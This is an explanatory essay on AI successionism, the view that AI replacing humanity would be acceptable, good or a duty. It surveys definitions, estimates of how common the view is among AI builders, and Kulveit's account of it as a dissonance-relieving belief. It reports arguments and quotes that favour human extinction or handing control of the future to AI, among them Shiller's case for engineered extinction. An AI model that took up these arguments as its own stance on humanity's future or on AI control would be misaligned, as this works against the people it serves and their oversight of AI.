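# Why successionist views spread among AI researchers and technologists

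## What successionism claims

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. It has supporters among AI researchers, technologists and a few philosophers. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Companies that hope to build it mostly say that it should serve people, and they pay researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals and values their makers intend. Many successionists object that if a machine becomes wiser and better than we are, it would be wrong to keep it as a servant.

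Successionism matters outside philosophy because some of the people who hold it build AI for a living. Why they came to believe it is disputed. A much-discussed explanation, from Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), is that the belief relieves the discomfort of building something dangerous. People use the word "successionism" for several different things, so the belief has to be defined before anyone can test that explanation.

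### Tolerable, good, or a duty

In one hypothetical future, the last human dies a century from now. People had fewer children each decade while machines took over one industry after another. There was no war or plague, and nobody suffered much. The machines still run the mines and power stations, prove theorems, and send probes to other stars, and they may or may not feel anything.

Most people would call this a catastrophe, if a gentle one. Successionists don't, but they differ in how far they go.

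The mildest successionists find the outcome tolerable. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who gave the view its name, defines a successionist in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) as someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts that. A person can meet this definition without seeing any value in AI. Critch's list of attitudes that lead to this acceptance begins with egoism. Someone who expects to die anyway, and who cares mainly about their own projects, may use powerful machines to finish those projects even if this harms everyone else. Other people on the list do care about the machines, such as those who think of AI systems as humanity's children.

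A researcher from a major AI company gave a warmer version of the view to the journalist Sigal Samuel, who reported it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He reasoned that because the AIs were trained on human text, the human spirit will in some sense live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with AI replacing humanity. As Samuel reports him, he thought the loss was bearable, but didn't claim that a world of machines would be better than a world with people in it.

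Tolerance in this sense differs from making the best of a disaster. The essay *why i am not a successionist* concedes that if human extinction is nearly inevitable, it is worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, but it rejects choosing the successor when we could have had human descendants instead. That seems the right place to draw the line, because trying to make a bad outcome less bad doesn't mean approving of it.

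Stronger successionists think the scenario would be good, and better than a future in which humans carry on. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts interviews and events on the subject, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. This ranking depends heavily on what the machines are like. It is easy to say what the universe has gained if they have richer experiences than ours, but much harder if they feel nothing. Some people therefore hold the view only conditionally. For example, the title of British cosmologist Martin Rees's episode of The Trajectory, Faggella's interview series, includes the phrase "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

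The strongest claim is that replacement is a duty. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended it in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. In Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* the argument runs as follows:

1. If we can make the world much better for those who come after us, and the cost to us is fairly small, then morality gives us a strong reason to do it.
2. Replacing our species with something better may be one way of doing it.
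3. We will plausibly be able, before very long, to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction, and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

Anyone who accepts this will think that the people in the scenario were right to die out and would have been wrong to try to survive. The premises also limit when the duty applies. It would not apply if the machines felt nothing, since they would arguably have no lives to go better, or if people were massacred, since that would hardly be a small sacrifice.

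These positions are easy to confuse, but a person can hold a weaker one without accepting the next stronger one. For example, someone can think the machines' world would be better and still believe that nobody may bring it about over the objections of eight billion living people.

Someone can also find little wrong with the scenario without being a successionist. The philosopher Émile Torres describes three families of views on human extinction in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (2025). People with an "equivalence" view hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. They would find little wrong with my gentle scenario, whether or not any machines were left at the end. People with a "further-loss" view also count as a loss everything that humanity would have gone on to do and enjoy. They could become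 successionists if they came to think that AI would carry on the things they value. "Pro-extinctionists" think that our disappearance would be an improvement, and they include the stronger kinds of successionists.

### Views that successionism resembles

Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings, through much longer lives, sharper minds and eventually "uploading" (running a person's mind on a computer). They hope that some version of us continues, so they would want to know whether any of the machines in the scenario above used to be people. *why i am not a successionist* uses evolution to explain how this differs from successionism. Humans descend from apes, and our own descendants may differ from us as much as we differ from chimps. The essay contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, painlessly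 sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

In practice, the border between transhumanism and successionism is blurry. A biologist Samuel met wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through. Critch calls the harsher form "sacrificial transhumanism", in which someone would give up humanity to get the transhumanist future.

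In a handover, by contrast, humanity survives but puts AI in charge of its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls support for this "handoverism" and distinguishes it from wanting humanity gone. Forethought, a research organisation, published an essay arguing that we should aim for a kind of "handoff" and worry mainly about getting the wrong kind. Someone who supports handover for the sake of the people living under it would regard the scenario as a failure, because those people died out.

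Descriptions of successionism often blend the handover of the world to AI with human extinction. Samuel's definition has successionists handing the world over to AI "even if that means we go extinct", which makes the handover the goal and extinction a result they would accept. Faggella's "worthy successor", read literally, is also a claim about who should determine the future, and it leaves open whether any humans survive. So a researcher can endorse a worthy successor without saying what should happen to humans.

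Accelerationism is a view about how fast AI should be developed. Someone may want AI as fast as possible because they expect it to cure cancer, yet be horrified at the thought of it replacing humans. A successionist may want to go slowly, since a rushed successor might not be a worthy one. People confuse the two views because effective accelerationism (e/acc) combines a call for speed with a tolerance of replacement. The movement urges the fastest possible AI development as part of a cosmic process, and its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

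Finally, a person can predict that AI will displace us without approving of it. Critch, for example, put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%, and he wants people to reduce it.

Elon Musk's posts about superintelligence seem to move from prediction toward endorsement. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis's essay in Arena, quotes him in 2014 hoping that we are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and adding that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and prepares it for the main one.) In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without the hope. On 5 October 2026 he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent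 critic of the AI industry, took this last post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read it in much the same way. Musk did not write that humans should disappear.

### The idea and its name

The idea is decades older than the word "successionism". In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, whose title reflects his idea that intelligent machines would be our offspring. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox published *Beyond Humanity* in 1996. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes their book as an open argument for human extinction that starts from the complaint that people suffer and then die.

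Such books had little to do with any working technology until AI became an industry. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism", meaning that Musk gave digital minds less weight merely because they were not human. Shiller's paper appeared in 2017 and e/acc in 2022.

Critch supplied the name in October 2024, "for lack of a better term", and it caught on within about a year. In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences, and in October Kulveit published an essay on how the view spreads. The writer Robert Wright interviewed Faggella in January 2026, and the published outline (Nonzero, 2026) had one segment on defining AI succession and another on whether Faggella was a "successionist". Samuel's article for Vox brought the word to a general audience in May 2026. She noted that not everyone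 she met around the symposium applied it to themselves.

By the end of 2026, much of the argument had moved to handover. In December, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) described handover as a hot topic.

### Torres's objection to the label

The day after Musk's post, Torres (2026) objected to the term itself in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres argues that journalists who write only about AI successionists leave readers with the impression that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants our species replaced. Torres thinks a great many others there want this too, and places them in the "TESCREAL" movement, an acronym for a cluster of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. According to Torres, most of them want "posthumans" to take over from biological humans and disagree with successionists only about where the posthumans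 should come from: they want to become posthuman themselves, while successionists would build new beings from scratch.

Torres breaks the programme into two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then let it replace humanity. Some people endorse the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres finds it wholly implausible because ordinary humans would be useless in a posthuman world and would use up resources that posthumans wanted, so there would be no reason to keep them.

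Torres's definition changes the count a great deal. Torres's examples of pro-extinctionists who are not AI successionists, and so fall outside the narrow definition, include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that we must merge with machines to survive; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone.

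I think Torres is half right. Torres usefully points out that a survey that finds few successionists doesn't show that everyone else wants *Homo sapiens* to continue. But the case for counting Altman and Amodei depends on Torres's forecast of what posthumans would do with the rest of us. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Critch's definition requires a person to foresee extinction and accept it, and someone who expects humans and posthumans to live side by side does not foresee it. People who expect this may be naive, but misjudging an outcome is different from wanting it, and an explanation of why a belief spreads has to start from the people who hold it.

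### Why it spreads and whether it is true

Kulveit asks why successionist ideas may spread "irrespective of their truth value". Whether the ideas are true is a separate question that calls for different evidence. Judging whether a world of conscious machines would be better than ours takes moral philosophy, and probably a good deal of work on consciousness. What a particular engineer reads, who his friends are, and what he would have to give up if he changed his mind can help explain why he thinks it would be better. A belief that comforts its holder may still be true, just as most people are right that the Earth goes round the Sun even though they believe it because a teacher told them.

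The separation isn't complete, because a belief can spread when people hear a good argument and accept it, and any account of the spread has to allow for that. Kulveit also isn't a neutral observer, since he calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous. One commenter on his essay thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and added that one could write a similar essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit replied that he could have used several examples. The commenter's point gives us a fair test. If an explanation fits the belief that AI will kill us just as well as the belief that it should replace us, it tells us little about successionism in particular.

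The explanations use some borrowed terms. A meme is an idea or story that people copy from one another. Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 by analogy with the gene. Memes that spread together form a memeplex. Memetic fitness is how well an idea spreads, whether or not it is true. A juicy rumour, for example, has high memetic fitness.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of acting against what one believes. A smoker who knows the risks can relieve it by quitting or, more easily, by deciding that the risks are exaggerated.

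In motivated reasoning, people scrutinise arguments for the conclusion they want less closely than arguments against it, usually without noticing. Dissonance is one reason people want a particular conclusion, and money, friendship and pride are others.

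## How common the view is among people who build AI

Nobody knows how many of the people who build AI are successionists. The evidence is mostly what a few observers have heard at conferences and parties, plus one researcher's estimate from his own conversations. The observers broadly agree that successionists are a small minority, and several add that the minority includes important people.

### What observers have heard

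Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works as a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in a March 2025 New Yorker essay that he had been hearing a "crazy" idea at AI conferences, that having children makes people too committed to the human species. The author David A. Price later asked him how common such thinking was, for an essay that the Wall Street Journal published in October 2025. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Lanier replied that AI researchers talk like this constantly when they get together socially.

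Lanier was describing a strong form of successionism, which holds that humans ought to get out of the way and that anyone who favours people over AI has caught a kind of mind virus. But he also told Price that few people believe this, and that those few hold very influential positions. Price called it a niche position.

Successionism can come up at many dinners even though few AI researchers believe in it. Suppose that 2 per cent of them are successionists (the number is invented), and that a researcher talks about the long-term future with 100 colleagues in a year. If those colleagues are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them is a successionist is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Most researchers would therefore have met one. And a group can spend a whole evening on an idea that only one of them believes, especially one as outrageous as this.

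The journalist Jasmine Sun goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences, and has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies. In a podcast recorded on 4 June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that some prominent people in the AI community are indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer that they didn't. She doesn't think this belief is common within the AI companies.

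Sun gave two examples. A man at a conference workshop told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans, whereas he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought that superintelligent AIs were more deserving and that preserving a future for them mattered more. Another man, whom she calls very influential, imagined on a walk with her that people would live pleasantly in virtual reality headsets, with no power over society. He then admitted that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

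In Sun's account, neither man said that humans should die out. The first wanted AIs to govern, and the second hardly cared who governed. Sun calls such people "successionist-lite", which seems about right. She doesn't say that either man worked at an AI company, so her examples don't show that people inside the companies hold the view, though others have reported meeting people there who do.

Sun asked many researchers at the companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all said they had no idea, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. Since she asked them all the same question, her interviews support a firm claim about how common that answer is. Her stories about the monkeys and the headsets came up in casual conversation, so they show only that such people exist.

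Ruxandra Teslo reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, after only three weeks in San Francisco. She had heard people there say that human extinction would be fine as long as our replacements were better than us, which is a conditional and fairly mild form of successionism, although it does include extinction. She thought the view was neither popular nor common, and that most of the people she was writing about wanted humanity to survive.

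### "Alarmingly common"

Teslo found that hope for a handover, which humanity would survive, was alarmingly common. In a 2023 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors also called a sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers and technology leaders. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* uses their sentence to help support the claim that a pro-extinction ideology is fairly widespread in Silicon Valley.

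The quotation is weak evidence that successionist views are common among people who build AI. As Truthdig presents it, the sentiment it describes is accelerationism, including opposition to restrictions on AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that some people who share this sentiment are deliberately racing to build AIs more intelligent than humans. Several large companies were doing that in 2023, and they mostly said it was for the benefit of humanity.

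The people in Truthdig's examples disagree about replacement. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, confirmed when asked that the consciousness his movement hopes to preserve need not be human. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator and also calls himself e/acc, wrote that the movement is not about replacing humans with robots and that more technology means more humans. Truthdig raises the possibility that statements like Tan's are marketing. If they are, we'd need other evidence of what Tan believes, because we can't infer his beliefs from the e/acc label.

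So the two most quotable statements that a view is alarmingly common are both about a related view rather than successionism. Other people's accounts are vaguer. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca) that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. He also mentioned more ordinary motives, such as money and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway. He cited public comments by people in the industry, which show that the view exists, but he did not estimate how many people hold it.

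Sigal Samuel went further in Vox and wrote that successionism is not a fringe view. Part of her evidence was that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to a symposium on the worthy successor, which she also attended. Their attendance is a reasonable sign that people in the industry take the idea seriously. It is weaker evidence that they agree with it, because people also go to events out of curiosity, to argue, or because a friend is speaking.

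### Critch's estimate

Andrew Critch is the only one of these sources to give a number. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that surprisingly many of the people he has met seem untroubled by the idea of causing human extinction for the sake of something else. He thinks the share of AI developers who feel this way is more than 1 per cent and "maybe as high as 10%". He bases this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

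Critch's estimate of 1 to 10 per cent deserves some weight, because he has worked on AI risk since 2012 and has had the relevant conversation far more often than most people. It is also suitably vague. But he wasn't running a survey, and he doesn't say how many hundreds of people he spoke to, whether he asked them all the same thing, or how he decided who counted. If he spoke to 300 people, his range would run from three people to thirty, and someone recalling a decade of conversations might easily be unsure which was closer.

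It's also hard to know which way Critch's sample is biased. Because he is known for worrying about extinction, he will hear more from colleagues who have thought about it and want to argue than from engineers who work on data pipelines and have no opinion on the subject. That would push his estimate up. But some successionists would surely avoid telling him that they were happy for him to die, which would push it down.

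Critch's estimate of 1 to 10 per cent also combines two views without separating them. The first is being okay with human extinction for the sake of other goals, which is compatible with plain selfishness. The second is that humanity doesn't deserve to survive, which is a much stronger opinion.

A narrower figure, 5 to 10 per cent, also circulates online. In the comments on Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), one reader asked another why he wasn't angry at the 5 to 10 per cent of people in AI development who would accept being supplanted, but gave no source for the figure. Critch is the most likely source, but his post doesn't give that range. Alexander's essay also came out about nine months before the post, so the figure may come from an earlier remark by Critch or someone else.

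The narrower figure is best avoided because it raises the bottom of the range from just over 1 per cent to 5 and sounds like the result of a measurement.

### What the surveys asked

As of late 2026, no published survey appears to have asked a large number of AI researchers whether they would approve of AI replacing humanity.

Some surveys cover related questions, and people sometimes misread them. In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent. It asked how likely various long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were, and 48 per cent of respensents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

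Numbers like these reached the general public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic when millions of people found out that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or higher. Many of them wondered why anyone would build something they thought might destroy us. People often forecast things they dread, so a high estimate doesn't show that a researcher doesn't mind the outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent and is one of the most vocal opponents of building superintelligence. Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, and could in principle either welcome the idea of replacement or be appalled by it.

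Answers to the AI Impacts question are also ambiguous because it gives extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent who is 90 per cent sure that AI will replace us, and thinks this would be wonderful, could report a 90 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome because he follows the question's wording. He could also report a very low chance because he doesn't consider replacement bad, and he would then give the same answer as an optimist who expects humans to flourish.

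When some people who work on existential risk explained how they had read a question about the chance of "human disempowerment", one of them said they would not count a future shaped by considered human preferences as disempowerment, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Some respondents may therefore not see a gentle replacement of humans as a loss.

Other critics think the extinction questions are too vague even for their own purpose. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the scenarios don't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or when. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern,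 and that this deserves at least one survey. She is right, but that is a separate question from whether those researchers would mind if humanity went extinct.

Surveys about machine consciousness don't help much either. Many successionists care whether the successors will feel anything, but a researcher who expects conscious machines may conclude that we should share the world with them, or that we shouldn't make them at all. And the egoists on Critch's list needn't care whether the machines are conscious.

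A better survey would have to be anonymous and distinguish weaker from stronger versions of the view. It might ask whether a future without humans could be acceptable if conscious AIs flourished in it, whether that future would be better than one with humans, and whether anyone should try to bring it about. Even then the results would be unreliable, because the share of successionists is probably small. If 2 per cent of 738 respondents said yes, that would be about 15 people, and a few careless or joking answers would change the result considerably. If successionists were twice as likely as other people to respond, a true share of 2 per cent would show up as nearly 4 per cent.

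Researchers can use a list experiment when people don't like to answer a question honestly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no one has to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

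The method is too imprecise here. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the number of statements each person agrees with has a standard deviation of about 1. The margin of error on the difference is then roughly 9 percentage points. That might be fine for measuring a belief held by a third of the population, but it is too wide to distinguish 2 per cent from zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 77,000 people per group.

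### The public

Truthdig cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In a September 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 63 per cent thought regulators should actively prevent the development of superintelligent AI.

Like the surveys of researchers, these polls measure worry and support for regulation, so they are weak evidence of successionist views. The 45 per cent who weren't worried, or had no opinion, might think the danger is science fiction or that governments will deal with it, and possibly hardly any of them welcome extinction. People also don't always mean exactly what they tell pollsters about such things. In a 2017 survey that Truthdig also cites, roughly 40 per cent of the US public said there was at least a 50 per cent chance that global warming would cause human extinction. Some of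 them probably meant that they were very concerned about the climate.

A poll asking the public about replacement would be useful, because any explanation based on the work of building AI needs a comparison. If 3 per cent of AI researchers and 3 per cent of dentists would accept replacement, there would be nothing special about building AI to explain. Similar rates are not far-fetched, since some people want humanity gone for environmental reasons, and others because they think life contains more suffering than happiness. A commenter on Alexander's essay said that a similar view felt like the default in much of their social circle. Another replied that he couldn't think of anyone he knew who saw life as suffering.

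The observers give some reason to think that the view is more common in AI circles than elsewhere. Lanier, Sun and Teslo all treat what they heard as startling, which suggests they don't often hear it from other people. But they might also find the view more startling when it comes from someone who builds AI than from someone in an unrelated job.

### Why impressions can mislead

The exchange between the two commenters shows how much such estimates depend on whom the estimator knows. The people quoted here also have overlapping contacts. Sun and Teslo both write about the AI scene in San Francisco, and a few talkative people may have supplied much of what they heard. We learn little from these reports about Chinese laboratories or the many employees who never go to conference workshops.

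Memory also distorts impressions of how common the view is. Someone who has had fifty conversations about AI is more likely to remember the man who called humans monkeys than the people who hoped AI would help with cancer. Writers then pick the more striking conversations from those they remember, because readers are less interested in engineers with ordinary opinions.

Headlines can also exaggerate how common and how extreme the view is. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarised Price's essay for the website Futurism. Price had called the position niche. His leading example was Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton told Price on the record that the end of humanity would be OK if we really were holding the universe back. This is a startling claim, but he didn't make it secretly,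 and it falls short of hoping that humanity will be wiped out. Landymore himself points out that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

Private conversation is harder to interpret. Successionists know that most people find their view repellent, and Samuel could attend the symposium only if she agreed to name nobody except the keynote speakers. This suggests that more people hold the view than say so publicly, and that off-the-record conversations are a better guide. But people also say things in private that they don't quite believe, to try out an idea or because they enjoy shocking a journalist. The man on the walk with Sun was musing about the future, and we don't know whether he would choose the future he described.

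Definitions are the biggest obstacle to estimating how common the view is. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, for example, Alexander says he could be fairly comfortable with AIs as our successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy, and he would be most willing if they didn't replace us by force. He doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default. He also thinks that if an alien fleet were on its way to kill us, humans should fight it, even if the aliens were more advanced than we are and had hopes and dreams of their own.

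Whether he counts as a successionist depends on the definition. He would presumably say that it could be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, but he would not accept replacement by whatever the AI companies happen to produce. He also does not fit Critch's definition, which covers only people who foresee extinction. A survey that asked whether replacement could ever be acceptable might find a large number of successionists, many of whom want the same AI safety measures as their critics.

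Head counts can also make the view seem more common than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people work on advanced AI and 2 per cent of them are successionists. That makes 400 people, enough to fill a 100-seat event four times. A journalist who went to all four events would meet hundreds of believers from well-known companies and might understandably conclude that the view dominated the industry, even though 98 per cent of the workforce didn't share it. Even if the share were only half of one per cent, successionists could fill the event once.

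### The range

Nearly all the witnesses dislike successionism, and several are trying to alarm people about it, so they have a reason to exaggerate how common it is. Yet Lanier calls the believers few, Sun doesn't think the belief is common in the companies, and Teslo doesn't think it is common at all. All three probably wouldn't say this if, say, a fifth of researchers were happy to see humanity end. Critch's upper figure of 10 per cent therefore looks like a sensible ceiling for the share who would accept human extinction.

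The lower bound is less clear. Critch thinks the share is above 1 per cent, but he may have met more than his share of successionists, and a few dozen vocal people could account for most of the anecdotes. The share who find replacement acceptable could therefore be anywhere from a fraction of 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a few per cent is the most reasonable guess. Fewer still must think replacement would be good or a duty, since anyone who thinks so also finds it acceptable. Many more may favour handover, or accept a successor under conditions as strict as Alexander's.

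We also can't tell from these estimates whether the share is growing. Critch wrote in 2024, Lanier spoke to Price in 2025, and Sun and Teslo reported in 2026, but they met different people and had different versions of the view in mind. The word, the articles and the events have certainly spread. The number of believers may have risen too, or people who already held the view may have become easier to find.

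A view held by a small share of people can still matter if those people are influential. Larry Page was running Google when he called Musk a speciesist, and a company's founder has far more say over what it builds than a typical engineer. Lanier's description of the people who hold the view as few but in positions of great influence fits the known cases better than any percentage does.

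## Kulveit's account: a belief that relieves the discomfort of building AI

People who have spent years making AI more capable have a strong reason to hope that very capable AI will turn out well, and Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bases his explanation of successionism on this kind of hope. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, first published on 28 October 2025, he argues that many people in AI suspect their work could end in disaster, that this is painful to think about, and that stories which ease the pain tend to catch on. One such story is that it would be fine, or even glorious, for AI to replace humans.

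Kulveit studies the conditions that allow successionism to spread, and mostly sets aside individual thinkers and their reasons.

### How the mechanism works

Kulveit focuses on how an idea can spread by removing a conflict between other things a person believes. Ideas also spread for other reasons. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful and because parents and governments teach it, and many religions spread partly by telling believers to convert others.

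He describes this in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. If you step down for a last stair that isn't there, your foot hits the floor too soon and your brain revises its model of the staircase. Kulveit says that errors can also arise between two models in the same head, and that you get cognitive dissonance when they make contradictory predictions and you can't drop either of them. One commenter doubted that this was a standard part of the theory, and Kulveit replied that it was fairly mainstream. At least one published paper defends the idea. *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance* (Kaaronen, 2018) argues that dissonance is a persistent prediction error among a person's more abstract beliefs.

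The account doesn't really need predictive processing, though. Another commenter pointed out that people want to be the hero of their own story, rather than predict that they are. That seems right, and it makes Kulveit's starting point look a lot like ordinary motivated reasoning. An engineer wants to be a good person, so he is less critical of arguments that he is one.

The same commenter wondered how much would be lost by dropping the talk of memes. We would lose the explanation of where the comforting story comes from. On Kulveit's account, nobody has to invent it on purpose. People recombine ideas they have picked up elsewhere and try out the results on each other. Listeners forget most of these combinations and repeat a few. If many listeners share a discomfort, they are more likely to repeat whatever eases it, and after enough rounds a story that closely fits the discomfort may be circulating.

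Kulveit calls this a search, which is a metaphor for people repeating some sentences more than others. He is confident that once the underlying dissonance is strong enough, some set of ideas will emerge to explain it away, and he is unsure only about which set it will be.

### Five sources of tension

The most important tension on Kulveit's list is what he calls the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for worrying about it, that if we create minds far more powerful than ours, it's hard to see why we would stay in control or why the future would reflect what we care about. Yet their work brings such minds closer. Almost nobody thinks of himself as a villain, so they have to resolve this conflict somehow.

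A second tension is sadness about becoming obsolete, which can arise even if AI never hurts anyone. A mathematician who has spent thirty years on her subject may be sad to think that a machine will soon do it better and much faster. Kulveit describes this as grief in advance for our achievements and our sense that we matter.

He also lists dread. A catastrophe that destroys everything of value is horrible to think about, so people have an incentive to believe that it's unlikely, or that it wouldn't really be a catastrophe. Another source of discomfort is the fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. People like to be on the winning side, so anyone who thinks AI is bound to win will find it uncomfortable to oppose it. Finally, people have learned from a few centuries of vaccines, railways and cheap food that technology generally makes life better, and the argument that AI might kill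 everyone clashes with that lesson.

Only some of these discomforts are conflicts between beliefs. The builder's dilemma is one, and so is the clash between faith in progress and the case for AI risk. Grief and dread are unpleasant even for someone whose beliefs are consistent. This difference affects what would bring relief. An engineer who stops building AI no longer has a builder's dilemma, but he hasn't escaped obsolescence or extinction, because his former colleagues are still building it.

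One commenter complained that only a small minority of people both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous, so the essay made the problem look wider than it was. Someone replied that this was only one of five tensions, and that together they probably affect many more people. That's true, but the broader tensions are less help in explaining why successionism appears among AI researchers in particular, because people outside AI, such as a retired teacher, can also feel grief, dread and a liking for progress.

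Kulveit thinks the tension grows as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) gets nearer, and that it is strongest in people who are socially close to those developing AGI. On this view, the research lead at an AI company feels the tension much more strongly than the retired teacher does.

### What a successful story has to do

According to Kulveit, a story that would remove all this tension has to tell you that working on AI makes you a hero, that you are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good.

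Successionism meets all three. Builders who hold this view can accept everything the pessimists say about AI displacing humans and still see the displacement as a great achievement that they are helping to bring about.

Kulveit says successionist ideologies are "less common" than other beliefs that relieve the discomfort of building AI. Popular alternatives include the beliefs that it's better for the good guys to develop AGI, that you have to be close to the action to make AI safe, and that the risk isn't very high. None of these requires anyone to welcome the end of the human race, which probably makes them more socially acceptable.

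An old formula from dissonance theory makes the competition easier to see. Kaaronen quotes it from early work by Leon Festinger, the psychologist who founded the theory. Add up everything that clashes with a given belief or action and call the sum D. Add up everything that supports it and call that C. The amount of dissonance then depends on

D / (D + C).

Suppose an engineer thinks his work might help to end humanity, and this thought counts against his job with a weight of 6. His salary, his friends at work and the interesting problems count in its favor with a total weight of 4. His dissonance is then 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. These weights are invented, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure real ones.

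He could bring this down in several ways:

- He could decide that a less careful company would build the same thing if his didn't. If that adds 5 to the supporting side, his dissonance falls to 6/15, or 0.4.
- He could decide that the risk is small. If its weight drops from 6 to 2, he is left with 2/6, or about 0.33.
- He could become a successionist. The end of humanity then moves from the reasons against his job to the reasons for it, and his dissonance is 0/10, which is zero.

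The engineer also has a daughter, and believing that it would be good for machines to replace people like her creates a new conflict. If that conflict has a weight of 5, his dissonance rises from zero to 5/15, or 0.33, the same as if he had decided that the risk is small. This may be why successionism is the less common choice, although Kulveit doesn't give this explanation. It should appeal mainly to people who can't convince themselves that the risk is small and who don't mind the replacement too much.

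The engineer could also quit. According to Kaaronen's summary, Festinger thought that changing one's behaviour was the simplest way to reduce dissonance. Kulveit says little about this option. But some people have left AI companies because they feared what the companies were building, and a full account of how builders handle the tension has to include them.

The three requirements also fit some kinds of successionist better than others. For a person who thinks replacement would be good, or a duty, the belief meets all three. It does less for the company researcher whom Sigal Samuel met, who found the loss of humanity merely bearable. The egoists on Andrew Critch's list, who want powerful AI for their own projects, aren't trying to be heroes. If most successionists turned out to be egoists, Kulveit's account would not explain most of them.

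### What a growth curve can't tell us

If successionism spread quickly, that would give little or no support to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose that 2 per cent of AI researchers hold the view today, and that the ratio of holders to non-holders grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. (These numbers are only an illustration. The ratio is easier to work with than the percentage, because 2 per cent multiplied by 1.3 every year would pass 100 per cent in the fifteenth year.) If p₀ is the share at the start and pₜ is the share after t years, then

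pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = 1.3ᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

The starting ratio is 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Ten years of growth multiply it by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, which brings it to about 0.281. As a share, that is 0.281 / 1.281, or 22 per cent.

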